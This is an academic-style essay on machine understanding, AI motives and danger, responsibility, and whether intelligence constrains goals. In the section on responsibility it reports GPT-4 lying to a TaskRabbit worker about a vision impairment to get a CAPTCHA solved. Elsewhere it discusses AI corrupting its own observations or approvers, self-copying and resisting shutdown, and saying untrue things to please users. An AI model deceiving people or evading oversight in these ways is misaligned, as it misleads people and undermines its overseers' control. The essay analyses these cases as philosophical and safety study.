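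Understanding and consciousness seem at least conceptually separable. A robot could have the consciousness of a dog without understanding any language, and a program might understand language without being conscious. Much of human understanding is also unconscious. Someone who hears "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" usually settles on one meaning without noticing that there is another. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) notes that the standard examples of representation in cognitive science are things like the mental map an animal uses to find its way, or the structure a listener's brain assigns to a sentence, rather than conscious perceptions. Searle can reply that these processes only contribute to understanding, which happens when a person becomes, or could become, aware of what the sentence means, but he would need a reason for tying understanding to awareness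 in this way.

Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, uses Block's distinction between *phenomenal* consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, and *access* consciousness, which is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. Masley claims that thinking and understanding mostly depend on neither, and that where they do depend on consciousness, it is the access kind, which current AI models can replicate. He compares "understand" to "lift". Only people and animals used to lift things, but nobody now objects to saying that a forklift does. The comparison doesn't settle much, because everyone already agreed that lifting something means raising it, whereas people disagree about what understanding is.

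Some people use "understand" for the experience of a meaning becoming clear. In that sense, a machine with no experiences understands nothing, and neither causal theories nor good answers in Chinese could show otherwise. But such a machine could still have states that are about hamburgers, draw the right conclusions from them, and correct its mistakes.

### Bender's octopus and parrots

Language models have made this a practical dispute, and the linguist Emily Bender has been the best-known critic of the idea that they understand. In 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a hyperintelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands, each with one person on it. By studying the patterns in their messages, the octopus learns to imitate one of the islanders well. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot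 know what the messages are about, because it has never seen anything on land. They draw the same conclusion about a system trained only on text. In 2021, Bender and three colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which combine pieces of language according to probabilities, without any reference to meaning.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that text about cats exists because of cats, so a causal chain connects cats to the model, though it is longer than the one through a person's eyes. The connection can also be less direct than cause and effect. A barometer indicates a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both. A clever enough octopus could also form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. Goldstein and Levinstein say that whether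 it would understand the catapult depends on what goes on inside the octopus, which the story does not specify. They add that many newer models take in images as well as text, so even a successful argument about text alone would not apply to them.

Their reply to the parrot argument is that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. A model that has to predict the next word of a physics textbook will do better if it has learned some physics. This seems correct as far as it goes. We can't tell how a system performs a task just from knowing that the task shaped it. Natural selection, for example, favored whatever helped animals reproduce, and this produced animals that can see.

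### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make a more careful argument that does not require speakers to have had contact with the things they talk about. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kinds of intentions. They conclude that language models' output is meaningless because the models have no such intentions.

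To show that intentions matter, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, because her intention determines what "bat" meant, not her listeners' interpretation. Intention also matters for words that are not ambiguous, because any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and something has to connect the speaker to one of them. For Sita to have the relevant intention, it is enough that her thought about a flying mammal explains why she said what she did, even if she made no conscious decision about what to mean.

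The case for intentions is fairly strong for human speakers, but the claim that language models have nothing similar is more doubtful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model first breaks text into fragments, chosen because they are common rather than meaningful. It then converts each fragment into a vector, a long list of numbers. "Bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment, so they conclude that the vector cannot determine which one the model means.

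But this is true only when the text enters the network. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then updates a word's vector using information from the words before it. "Bat" will have one vector after a passage about caves and another after a passage about cricket. The network can thus recover the information that the original vector left out, though the difference between these vectors may not amount to an intention.

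Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model learns only to predict fragments of text, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which fragments go together. The reply to the parrot argument applies here too. By their own definition, someone has implicit beliefs about a subject if they have internal states that correspond to its parts and vary as those parts do. Researchers can investigate whether a network has such states.

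Others deny that a speaker needs a specific intention. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Peano, and her only belief about him is false, since Gödel proved it. But when she repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. A language model gets its names from the same community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that someone who borrows a name has to intend to use it as others do. A person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument therefore still depends on showing that a model can't have even this modest intention.

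Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that people learn things from chatbots. If an ant crawling across sand happened to leave a trail in the shape of an English sentence, a passerby could read it by pretending that an English speaker had written it. They call the result "ersatz meaning", and think that a chatbot's answers have meaning only in this sense. But the ant's sentence would be true only by luck, while a chatbot's answers are true often enough for people to rely on them. The pretense doesn't explain this difference, which presumably has something to do with the human writing in the training data.

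### Libraries and librarians

Lederman and Mahowald develop an explanation of this kind, which they call *bibliotechnism*. On this view, language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and photocopiers, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the wind blew the page into the machine, because it has the right causal connection to an author who was writing about him.

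New sentences can get their meaning in a similar way. Suppose a simple program takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its data. "Plato was born in 1564" is false but meaningful, because the words have meanings and the program preserves the sentence's structure. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models do this in a more complicated way. The models reliably produce text that a reader can understand because their training text is understandable, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

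Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the models respond only to statistical patterns. If a community spoke a language with exactly the same sentences as English but entirely different meanings, a model trained on its writing would end up identical to one trained on English. But a photocopier would also treat the two languages identically. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have the meaning of the original, so a device can apparently preserve meaning without detecting it.

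Lederman and Mahowald raise a harder problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and describe them. It produced the name "Marion Starlight" and described someone who wrote a pamphlet criticizing the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so the name can't have inherited this reference from the training data.

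The reference might instead come from the model's makers, users or readers, but each option faces an objection. A thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the display still refers to that temperature because its maker intended it to work that way. But Lederman and Mahowald doubt that a model's words would lose their meaning if its makers had built it for a different purpose, such as measuring the probabilities of sentences. The reference doesn't seem to depend on the user either, since the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random text generator had produced the prompt. Being useful to readers also seems insufficient for reference. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before wet weather, people could learn to rely on it, but the frog would not be speaking English.

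If the model had beliefs and intentions, the problem would disappear, because it could have intended the new name to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that such cases are some evidence that language models have these attitudes, in the undemanding sense that interpretationists give them. They do not take this to mean that the models are conscious or highly intelligent. They note that many philosophers think fish have beliefs and desires, though few people worry that fish are superintelligent.

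A defender of bibliotechnism can reply that the new name, "Marion Starlight", could be shorthand for whoever fits the description of her. The words in that description are old ones with inherited meanings, and together they pick out Robespierre. This reply is incomplete, because on the standard theory someone still has to intend the name as shorthand. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the simpler view that most of a model's text has meaning but its invented names do not.

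### The Othello experiment

All of these arguments depend on assumptions about what happens inside a model, and researchers can test some of those assumptions. A 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues has become the standard example. They trained a network of the same type as GPT only to predict the next move in games of Othello, in which two players place black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares. The training data were lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules and no description of the board.

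At its best, the network chose a legal move 99.99 percent of the time. It might have done this by memorizing games, so the researchers trained it again without the quarter of possible games that began with one of the four opening moves. When they tested this version on the full range of games, 99.98 percent of its moves were legal. Yetman argues that a look-up table could not do this, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 gives no answer for 13 × 12.

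The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They trained a *probe*, a small separate program, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. This result alone does not show that the network used a representation of the board. Its activity might have contained only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough of the rules to work out the board from them.

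To rule this out, the researchers edited the part of the network's activity that the probe used to identify the state of a square, so that it encoded a different state. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even though the list of moves it had received was the same, so it had been using the encoding to predict moves. The edits worked even for arrangements of pieces that no legal game could produce.

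Yetman holds that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it makes the system's behavior reliable in varied conditions, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behavior. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates with it, but not when they use it to soak up spilled milk. The board encoding meets all four conditions. Yetman concludes that representations drive at least some of what language models do, but takes no position on whether they represent the world or only text, or on whether the models understand anything.

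Other researchers have suggested that the Othello network works out its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the rules of Othello are a bit like a grammar, so learning them may not require any knowledge of the physical world. But there is similar evidence for real-world subjects. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark could read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the internal activity of Llama 2, a model trained only on text.

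Searle could accept all of this. The man in the room might keep a sheet with 64 marks and update them according to the rules, without knowing that they represent a board or that anyone is playing a game. Searle could add that the encoding is about Othello only because the researchers know the game, and that it would fit any other activity with the same structure equally well.

The experiment makes it harder to say that the encoding is about something *only* because people interpret it. The encoding tracked the state of the game before anyone examined it, and the network's moves depended on it. A supporter of a causal theory can point to this reliable connection. A teleosemantic theorist can say that training preserved the encoding because it helped the network predict moves, which gave the encoding the function of tracking the board. Goldstein and Levinstein make this case. They acknowledge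 that training adjusts a network in a chosen direction, while mutations in evolution are random, but they think either process can give a state a function. Searle can still say that real aboutness requires at least the potential for consciousness, but the experiment does not support that claim, so he would have to defend it separately.

### Representing and acting

Goldstein and Levinstein reach separate conclusions about whether language models represent the world and whether they are disposed to act in it. They test for representation using five conditions from different philosophical theories. A model's internal states must carry information, cause behavior, take part in recognizable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They find strong evidence that language models satisfy all five, though they discuss failures, such as models that learn "A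 is B" but cannot answer questions about "B is A".

Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether the models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires. Agents that write software provide some evidence that they do, since they divide a large task into smaller ones, run tests, and revise their plans when something fails. But a user supplies the goal, each session typically starts with no memory of the last, and a small change in wording can produce very different behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability the most serious problem. One possible response is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals. Another is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes pursues it by saying things it does not believe. They do not think the evidence is good enough to decide.

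These conclusions are consistent, because a system could represent a subject in detail without any stable tendency to act on it. If understanding a sentence requires only the right kind of representation, doubts about whether language models have goals are no reason to deny that they understand.

### A hard case from mathematics

A proof of something that nobody knew before would be a hard test for all of these accounts. For example, the invariant subspace problem is whether every well-behaved operator (a rule that transforms the points of a space) on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nontrivial region into itself. Suppose that nobody knew the answer until a language model proved it to be no by constructing an operator with no such region, and that mathematicians checked the proof and found no mistake.

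The model could not have looked up the answer, since nobody knew it. Its lack of experience with the subject matter is also a weak objection, because human mathematicians have never seen or touched an infinite-dimensional space. They learn about such spaces largely by reading and working through proofs.

Searle would say that the model produced symbols that are a proof for the people who read them, and that a human reader was the first to understand the proof. This view is consistent, but it implies that a new mathematical argument would have existed for a time before anyone understood it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the proof had only ersatz meaning, although mathematicians could gain real knowledge by reading it as if a colleague had written it.

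Causal theorists have trouble with this case because mathematical objects do not cause anything, so it is unclear how thoughts could be about them. They already had the same trouble with human thoughts. Teleosemantic theorists would ask whether training had given the model internal states with the function of tracking mathematical structure. The proof would suggest that it had, but confirming this would take experiments like the ones on the Othello network.

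The idea that meaning depends on connections between concepts fits mathematics best, because mathematicians define a term by what follows from it. A model that found a new proof would plainly have a good command of those connections. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electronic AND gate follows the same pattern as the word "and" without meaning anything by it. This is a good objection to saying that a single gate understands "and", but it is less convincing against a system that combines many concepts correctly in an argument nobody had made before.

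Bibliotechnists would have to explain how a library could contain an operator that no author had described. They could say that the model assembled the description from words with inherited meanings, as GPT-4 did when it described Marion Starlight. Dennett would say that the model understands the problem if the best way to predict its behavior is to treat it as a mathematician who understands the problem. One could test this by removing an assumption from the proof and asking the model which step now fails. Dennett would expect a model that understood the proof to find the step. Searle's argument allows a program to answer perfectly, so he could expect the same answer and still deny that the model knew what an operator was.

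## Whether a machine without real motives can be dangerous

Searle's 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, titled "What Your Computer Can't Know", appeared in The New York Review of Books and also covered a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. His argument that superintelligent computers are no threat runs roughly as follows:

1. The danger Bostrom describes is that a superintelligent machine will destroy us out of malice.
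2. A machine can be malicious only if it has real motives.
3. Only conscious beings have real motives.
4. Computers are not conscious.
5. Therefore there is no real danger of superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves".

The premise that real motives require consciousness relies on a distinction between two kinds of fact. *Observer-independent* facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks, while *observer-relative* facts hold only because of people's attitudes. Searle's examples, repeated in The Hedgehog Review (2014), are mountains and molecules for the first kind and money and marriage for the second. Searle put machine computation in the second group because he had long held that it depends on an observer's interpretation. In passages quoted in New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), he says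 that the electrical changes inside a pocket calculator are observer-independent, but that only a person literally adds 2 and 2.

Motives, like money, depend on minds, but a motive depends only on the mind of whoever has it. In a 1995 book, Searle used the example of pain, which exists only if somebody feels it. A patient with backache still has it even if the doctor doesn't believe them. On Searle's view, a person's desire to win at chess is real in the same way, while a computer's "desire" to win exists only because people attribute it to the computer, much as a banknote has value only because people accept it.

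Searle conceded that for many purposes only behavior matters, so nobody needs to care whether a computer that flies airplanes is conscious. He also conceded that it is easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognize.

Searle's concession about robots weakens his conclusion. By his own account, the robots would kill people without having any motives, so a machine doesn't need motives to be deadly. He denied that machines would do this "all by themselves", which could mean "from motives of their own" or "without any person having intended it". His premises support his conclusion only in the first sense, but people who worry about AI mostly have the second in mind.

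### Harm without malice

Unintended harm is common, and computers already cause some of it. Rob Bensinger's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives an example. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trading decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million, although the code had no motives and its programmers did not intend the loss.

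Bensinger also points out that Bostrom anticipated Searle's objection. *Superintelligence* defines its subject in a way that is "noncommittal regarding qualia", leaving open whether the machine has conscious experience. In a note, Bostrom says that a machine could have "true intentionality", contrary to Searle, but that the question seems irrelevant to the book. It is therefore a misreading to assume that the danger Bostrom describes involves malice. The machine he has in mind gets steadily better at science and planning, and treats people as resources or competition because the highest-scoring plans happen to involve treating them that way. Bensinger compares it to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them.

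Chalmers had made a similar point in 2010. Forumite (2022), in *Searle vs Bostrom*, asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum whether Searle's review undermined their work on AI, and one replied by quoting Chalmers. For the purposes of his argument, Chalmers measured intelligence entirely by a system's physical outputs. If those outputs appear superintelligent, he wrote, they will have "a transformative impact on the rest of the world" whether or not the system is truly conscious or intelligent. The same user objected to Searle's use of a comparison between human thought and a spell-checker as evidence that computers have no psychological states. A spell-checker's lack of desires doesn't show that no program could have them.

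Another skeptic, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had argued that AI would remain a tool because nobody would soon be able to build a machine human enough to be "intentionally evil". The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that his main concern was "the ability to make high-quality decisions", not consciousness. By quality Russell meant expected utility, which is how good a decision's results are on average, by a standard that people presumably supply. That standard may leave out things people care about. If a system optimizes a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values.

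Suppose a program plans a delivery van's route, and its score depends only on when the parcels arrive. The plan also determines how much room the van leaves for cyclists. Leaving less room saves a few seconds, so the plan with the best score leaves almost none. The program has no hostility toward cyclists, and making it conscious would not make the roads safer unless that also changed the score.

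Hibbard adds two ways a powerful system could go wrong without malice. It might corrupt its own observations so that things look better than they are, or it might alter whatever approves its actions, which could mean altering people. Hibbard also objects to Searle's remark later in the review that inner mental processes matter and that behavior is "irrelevant" if those processes are wrong. Hibbard thinks this is backwards. Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, and his remark is reasonable advice for someone trying to create a conscious mind. But a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car has reason to care about its inner processes only as a guide to what the car will do.

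Searle's own example of successful duplication also counts against him. He wrote that an artificial heart, unlike a computer model of one, has the real heart's causal power to pump blood. Ned O'Gorman replied in The Hedgehog Review that the artificial heart duplicates the real one in only one respect, since it cannot skip a beat in a moment of terror. A machine might likewise duplicate only the brain's power to choose actions that bring about a result, and that power would be enough to make it dangerous.

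### The clerk who gives checkmate

The Knight Capital case only partly answers Searle, because faulty code can lose money without adapting to people's efforts to stop it, whereas Bostrom's machine would keep finding new ways to reach a result when people got in its way. A version of Turing's paper chess machine shows how this could happen without a motive.

Suppose that the written instructions are as good as a modern chess engine's, and that the clerk who follows them has unlimited patience and no knowledge of chess. Each time the opponent moves, the clerk looks up the move, does a great deal of arithmetic, and copies out a string of letters and numbers. The clerk does not know that this is a game and wants nothing from it. The strings still avoid the opponent's traps, cut off the opponent's king when it runs for the corner, and eventually deliver checkmate.

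Searle could say that the real motive belonged to whoever wrote the instructions, as it did with the killer robots. That is plausible if the author wanted the instructions to produce wins. But suppose the author mistakenly made the instructions give the highest score to positions in which the opponent has no pawns. The clerk's moves would then capture pawns just as persistently, even when they could have given checkmate, although nobody involved wanted this.

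Searle denied that Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, had literally played chess. He argued that Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing and that his queen was under threat, while Deep Blue was conscious of nothing. Bensinger responds by imagining a person trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. This person would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue promotes and how well it promotes them, but would not care whether it meets the definition of a chess player.

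In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström accepts the Chinese room argument for the sake of discussion but rejects what Searle infers from it. Searle had admitted that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behavior of a human brain. Such a computer would contain structures that function as beliefs and desires, even if they were not real ones. Häggström calls these "z-beliefs" and "z-desires", with the *z* short for "zombie". If a person can form a new desire to wipe out humanity, the duplicate can form a new z-desire to do so.

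Häggström also gives a more ordinary example. A chess program scores positions with a formula and adjusts its numbers by playing many fast games against itself. It may come to give high scores to positions with both rooks on the c-file, one of the board's columns, when the pawns are arranged in a certain way. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Häggström sees no reason why a far more capable machine could not acquire a z-desire to get rid of people in the same unsupervised way.

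In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine defends Searle's conclusion by arguing that computers want nothing and so are no more likely to rise up than tables and chairs. The comparison is fair as far as wanting goes, but the clerk's instructions, unlike a table, specify what to do when someone gets in the way. Levine argues more convincingly that consciousness probably doesn't just appear once a machine processes enough information, since a mouse can feel fear and desire while a laptop apparently cannot. But this supports only the premise that computers are not conscious, which Häggström and Bensinger do not need to dispute.

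Searle could not easily argue instead that a machine without consciousness could never plan well enough to be a threat, since the Chinese room assumes that a program without understanding can perform as well as a person. Bensinger admits that such planning might require consciousness, because nobody knows what problem, if any, consciousness evolved to solve.

### The best case for Searle

Searle's side has a stronger argument than the one about malice. If a machine's motives exist only in an observer's description of it, it is unclear what justifies the observer in predicting what it will do in a situation it has never faced. Someone who badly wants an inheritance may be dangerous in ways they have never shown before, because they still have that desire in new situations. But an observer who says that Deep Blue wants to win has only summarized how it moves its pieces. Those moves fit the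 description "it wants to reach positions that its formula scores highly" equally well. The two descriptions imply the same moves on the board but could imply different behavior elsewhere. For example, a person who wanted to win at any cost might drug Kasparov's coffee, but nobody ever had reason to expect that of Deep Blue.

The same doubt applies to Häggström's comparison, which uses "z-desire" both for a pattern people have observed in a program's moves, putting rooks on the c-file, and for a prediction that a machine nobody has built would try to wipe out humanity. Using the same word for both does not make the prediction more likely. In a letter praising the review, McGinn (2014) wrote that much current talk about computation confuses the information that is really in a system with the information people project onto it. Careless talk about what machines want could involve a similar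 confusion.

But the observer can use more than the description to predict what the machine will do. Searle accepted that the physical changes inside a computer are observer-independent, and these changes determine what a chess computer would have done if its opponent had moved differently. An engineer who knows that Deep Blue can only choose between legal chess moves can be sure that it will never drug anyone's coffee. If a machine can instead send emails and make bank transfers, the engineer has to find out how it scores those options. The engineer can therefore base predictions about new situations on how the machine selects its actions and which actions are open to it, and can investigate both without settling whether it is conscious.

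Observer-relative facts are also less arbitrary than Searle's examples suggest. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi pointed out that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, but that sand is never food. Searle's published reply did not discuss the example. What a machine is trying to do may similarly depend partly on how an observer describes it, but some descriptions are wrong. Someone who assumed that Deep Blue was trying to lose would have repeatedly mispredicted the results of its games.

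Interpretationists go further and say that a desire is real if attributing it to a system predicts the system's behavior well enough. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, calls this a *shallow* theory because it treats a desire as a disposition of the whole system to respond appropriately across a wide range of situations. *Deep* theories treat a desire as an internal state that represents something and helps to cause behavior. A shallow theory removes Searle's contrast between real motives and described ones, but it leaves open how the machine will behave in new situations. If the machine does something unexpected, the interpretationist can only say that the description was wrong. A deep theory would give researchers an internal state to look for before the machine did anything unexpected.

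Dennett's version of interpretationism has a safeguard against attributing anything richer than the predictions require. A thermostat cannot distinguish rooms and boilers from other things, so Dennett would not say that it has beliefs about them. By the same rule, we should not attribute desires to Deep Blue about anything beyond the chessboard. The rule is sensible, but it also limits how reassuring a description can be. An observer who has only seen a machine do harmless things knows no more about what it would do in a very different situation than an observer who attributes a sinister motive to it.

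### What a chatbot could want

Chess computers at least have an obvious aim. Frankish argues that it is much harder to say what a chatbot's aim could be, even for someone who readily attributes minds to machines.

To test whether a chatbot has beliefs, Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where his bride was, and which town a fan named Sally should visit to see where her favorite author married. The answers were all consistent with a wedding in Berdychiv. Frankish thinks the only practical way to predict these answers is to attribute to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married there. On a shallow theory of belief, ChatGPT therefore has this belief and millions of others.

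But people speak because they want something, such as to inform or persuade someone. Dennett's method is to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and Frankish says that a language model has no needs. It does not have to find food, reproduce or keep its friends, and telling someone about Balzac does it no good. This puzzles Frankish, because treating the model as a speaker predicts what it will say, even though it seems to have no reason to say anything.

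Frankish's solution is that the model wants only to play what he calls the *chat game*. The single player receives text from an unknown source and must give replies that are cooperative by human standards, which means informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for instance by asking for fiction or verse. On this account, ChatGPT says that Balzac married in Berdychiv because it believes this is a good move in the game. It doesn't want to inform anyone, and it is "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means to do with wanting.

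Frankish considers a simpler alternative, that the model only wants to predict the next word. To predict its answers about Balzac this way, an observer would have to attribute to it extremely detailed beliefs about word sequences, which would be no easier than predicting them from its design. He also considers whether people might only be playing the chat game. He answers that what people say fits with everything else they do, and that explaining all of it requires a much wider range of desires.

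The claim about needs seems to be the weaker part of the argument. Frankish says a chess computer has no needs, yet he credits it with a desire to play chess because this is the simplest description that predicts its moves. If prediction is the test, a model has richer desires whenever attributing them helps us predict its behavior better. For a chatbot that only produces text, attributing them may not help. The case is different for a language model agent that also searches websites and books train tickets, because its words fit into a pattern of other actions. Frankish gave this reason for attributing more desires to people. Goldstein and Levinstein thought the evidence did not yet settle whether such agents have stable desires.

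A model that only plays the chat game could still do harm. If a session's instructions ask for a letter persuading a pensioner to hand over their savings, writing a persuasive letter is a good move. Frankish would say that the model was not trying to persuade anyone, but the pensioner would still lose the money.

### Malice, blame and responsibility

Searle's point matters more to how people should judge a machine after it has done harm. Malice requires a motive, so if machines have none, a machine that kills someone has not murdered them, and it makes no sense to resent it or to punish it for revenge. Consciousness also affects what people owe machines. Bensinger notes that if an advanced AI turned out to be conscious, we would have to take its well-being into account, even if our predictions about its behavior stayed the same.

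O'Gorman did not find Searle's review reassuring, because people already treat computers as if they had beliefs and desires. One risk is that a company can blame its software for a decision its managers should answer for. If software has no motives, somebody else has to take responsibility.

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) tries to establish who should answer for a machine's actions. The argument begins with a test of GPT-4 by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, and it asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the researchers prompted the model to reason about its reply, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved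 the puzzle. The researchers had guided the model at several points, but they had not told it to lie. If the lie was the model's own action, the model might seem to be the one that should answer for it.

Calderonio gives the example of a fully automated car factory that runs only when a person presses a start button. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots redesign the car to work without it. Nobody planned the new design, and the person at the button could not have foreseen it. Calderonio nevertheless denies that the robots decided anything, because they only executed a program that allowed them to adapt. A factory that can make any object on request does not decide anything either, since someone must still start it and tell it what to make. On this view, the person who pressed the button remains responsible. Likewise, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon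 is responsible if it kills the wrong person, because the commander could have left it off and knew that it might make mistakes.

One objection is that people also respond to triggers, such as alarm clocks. Calderonio answers that a person can hear the alarm and stay in bed, while the factory cannot refuse to start. Programming it to refuse at random would not change this, because the refusal would come from the programmer's decision, not the factory's. For the same reason, Calderonio does not think using an AI system counts as delegation in the full sense. A program cannot accept or decline a task, whereas an employee who accepts one takes on some of the responsibility for it.

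The button seems less important than Calderonio suggests. A paramedic who restarts a patient's heart is not responsible for everything the patient does afterwards, although none of it would have happened otherwise. Calderonio could reply that the patient can choose new purposes and the factory cannot. But then the argument depends on whether machines have a will of their own, the point Searle's critics dispute, rather than on who starts them. Calderonio also suggests that GPT-4 failed to copy itself or resist shutdown in the same test because only living things can truly act. One model's failure in one test is weak evidence for such a general claim.

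The person who starts a system is not always the right one to blame. The clerk who knows no chess starts every move but does not know what the moves are for. If the moves did harm, it would be more reasonable to hold responsible whoever wrote the instructions, or whoever hired the clerk knowing what the instructions could do. With a language model agent, the developer, the company that offers it and the user may each know something the others do not.

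Calderonio's conclusion about human responsibility can hold despite these objections, because it does not require machines to lack agency. A dog acts on its own desires, but its owner may still be responsible for a bite. Responsibility is harder to assign when someone starts a system knowing that its effects are unpredictable, and it does harm months or years later. Calderonio is inclined to still hold this person responsible, but admits that such responsibility does not fit easily into the usual legal and moral categories of intent, fault and causation.

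## Instrumental rationality and whether intelligence constrains goals

The clerk with the paper chess machine would play for pawns instead of checkmate, just as skilfully, if someone changed only how the instructions score positions. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, makes the same separation in general. It describes an agent with two sets of numbers: probabilities, which represent what the agent expects each action to lead to, and *utilities*, which represent how much it values each outcome. To get the *expected utility* (EU) of an action *a*, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome *o* by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

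EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An agent that is instrumentally rational in this strict sense chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The theory describes how agents ought to choose, and people often don't follow it.

Suppose three programs can each control a sluice gate beside a field. Opening the gate (action A) floods the field (outcome X) with probability 0.9. Keeping it shut (action B) still leaves a 0.2 probability of a flood, because the river may overflow. All three programs use these probabilities and value a dry field at 0. They differ only in how they value a flood.

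| Program | Utility of a flood | EU of opening (A) | EU of keeping shut (B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a rice grower | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | A |
| For a wheat grower | −1 | −0.9 | −0.2 | B |
| For neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | No reason to pick either |

The programs' beliefs are identical, and better measurements would not make their choices agree. If the probability of a flood after opening the gate turned out to be 0.99, the first program would have more reason to open it and the second more reason to keep it shut. The third would still have no reason to do either, and no use for the measurements. As Bostrom notes, the value of information in formal models depends on how much it improves an agent's decisions, so information that will never affect a decision has no value. Searle would deny that any of the programs had real motives, but that would not change whether the field flooded.

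### Belief and desire

The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, which also requires a desire. The sluice gate example fits this view well, because the forecast helps a program achieve its goal but doesn't determine whether a flood is worth having.

Hume's opponents think that some beliefs, such as the belief that an action is wrong, motivate people by themselves. If so, a very intelligent agent might acquire these beliefs, and the motives that come with them, just by getting better at finding the truth. Bostrom thinks intelligence and goals could be independent even if Hume was wrong. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override the motivating beliefs, it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them, or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to human beliefs and desires.

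Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from richer ideas of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, since the man could still plan flawlessly to move all his suffering to Tuesday, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean this skill at planning.

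### Definitions that include goals

Some definitions tie intelligence to goals more closely. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions from psychology and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To formalize this, they describe an agent that sends actions to its environment and receives observations and a reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

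In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one. A player who noticed that the coins were biased might do better by changing the guess. The full measure of intelligence combines an agent's expected reward across a vast range of such environments.

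Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they think its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This seems too strong, since anyone who could read the third sluice program's forecasts could check their accuracy. Legg and Hutter could answer that the checker is treating accuracy as the program's goal. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) avoids the issue by measuring the computational capacity that makes it possible to achieve goals, without specifying any goals.

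Even on Legg and Hutter's definition, an intelligent agent only needs to be able to pursue some goal. The environment determines what earns a reward, and they put no moral limits on what that can be. If the coin game rewarded wrong guesses, the same agent would learn to guess wrong. Including goals in the definition of intelligence therefore doesn't tell us which goals an intelligent system will have.

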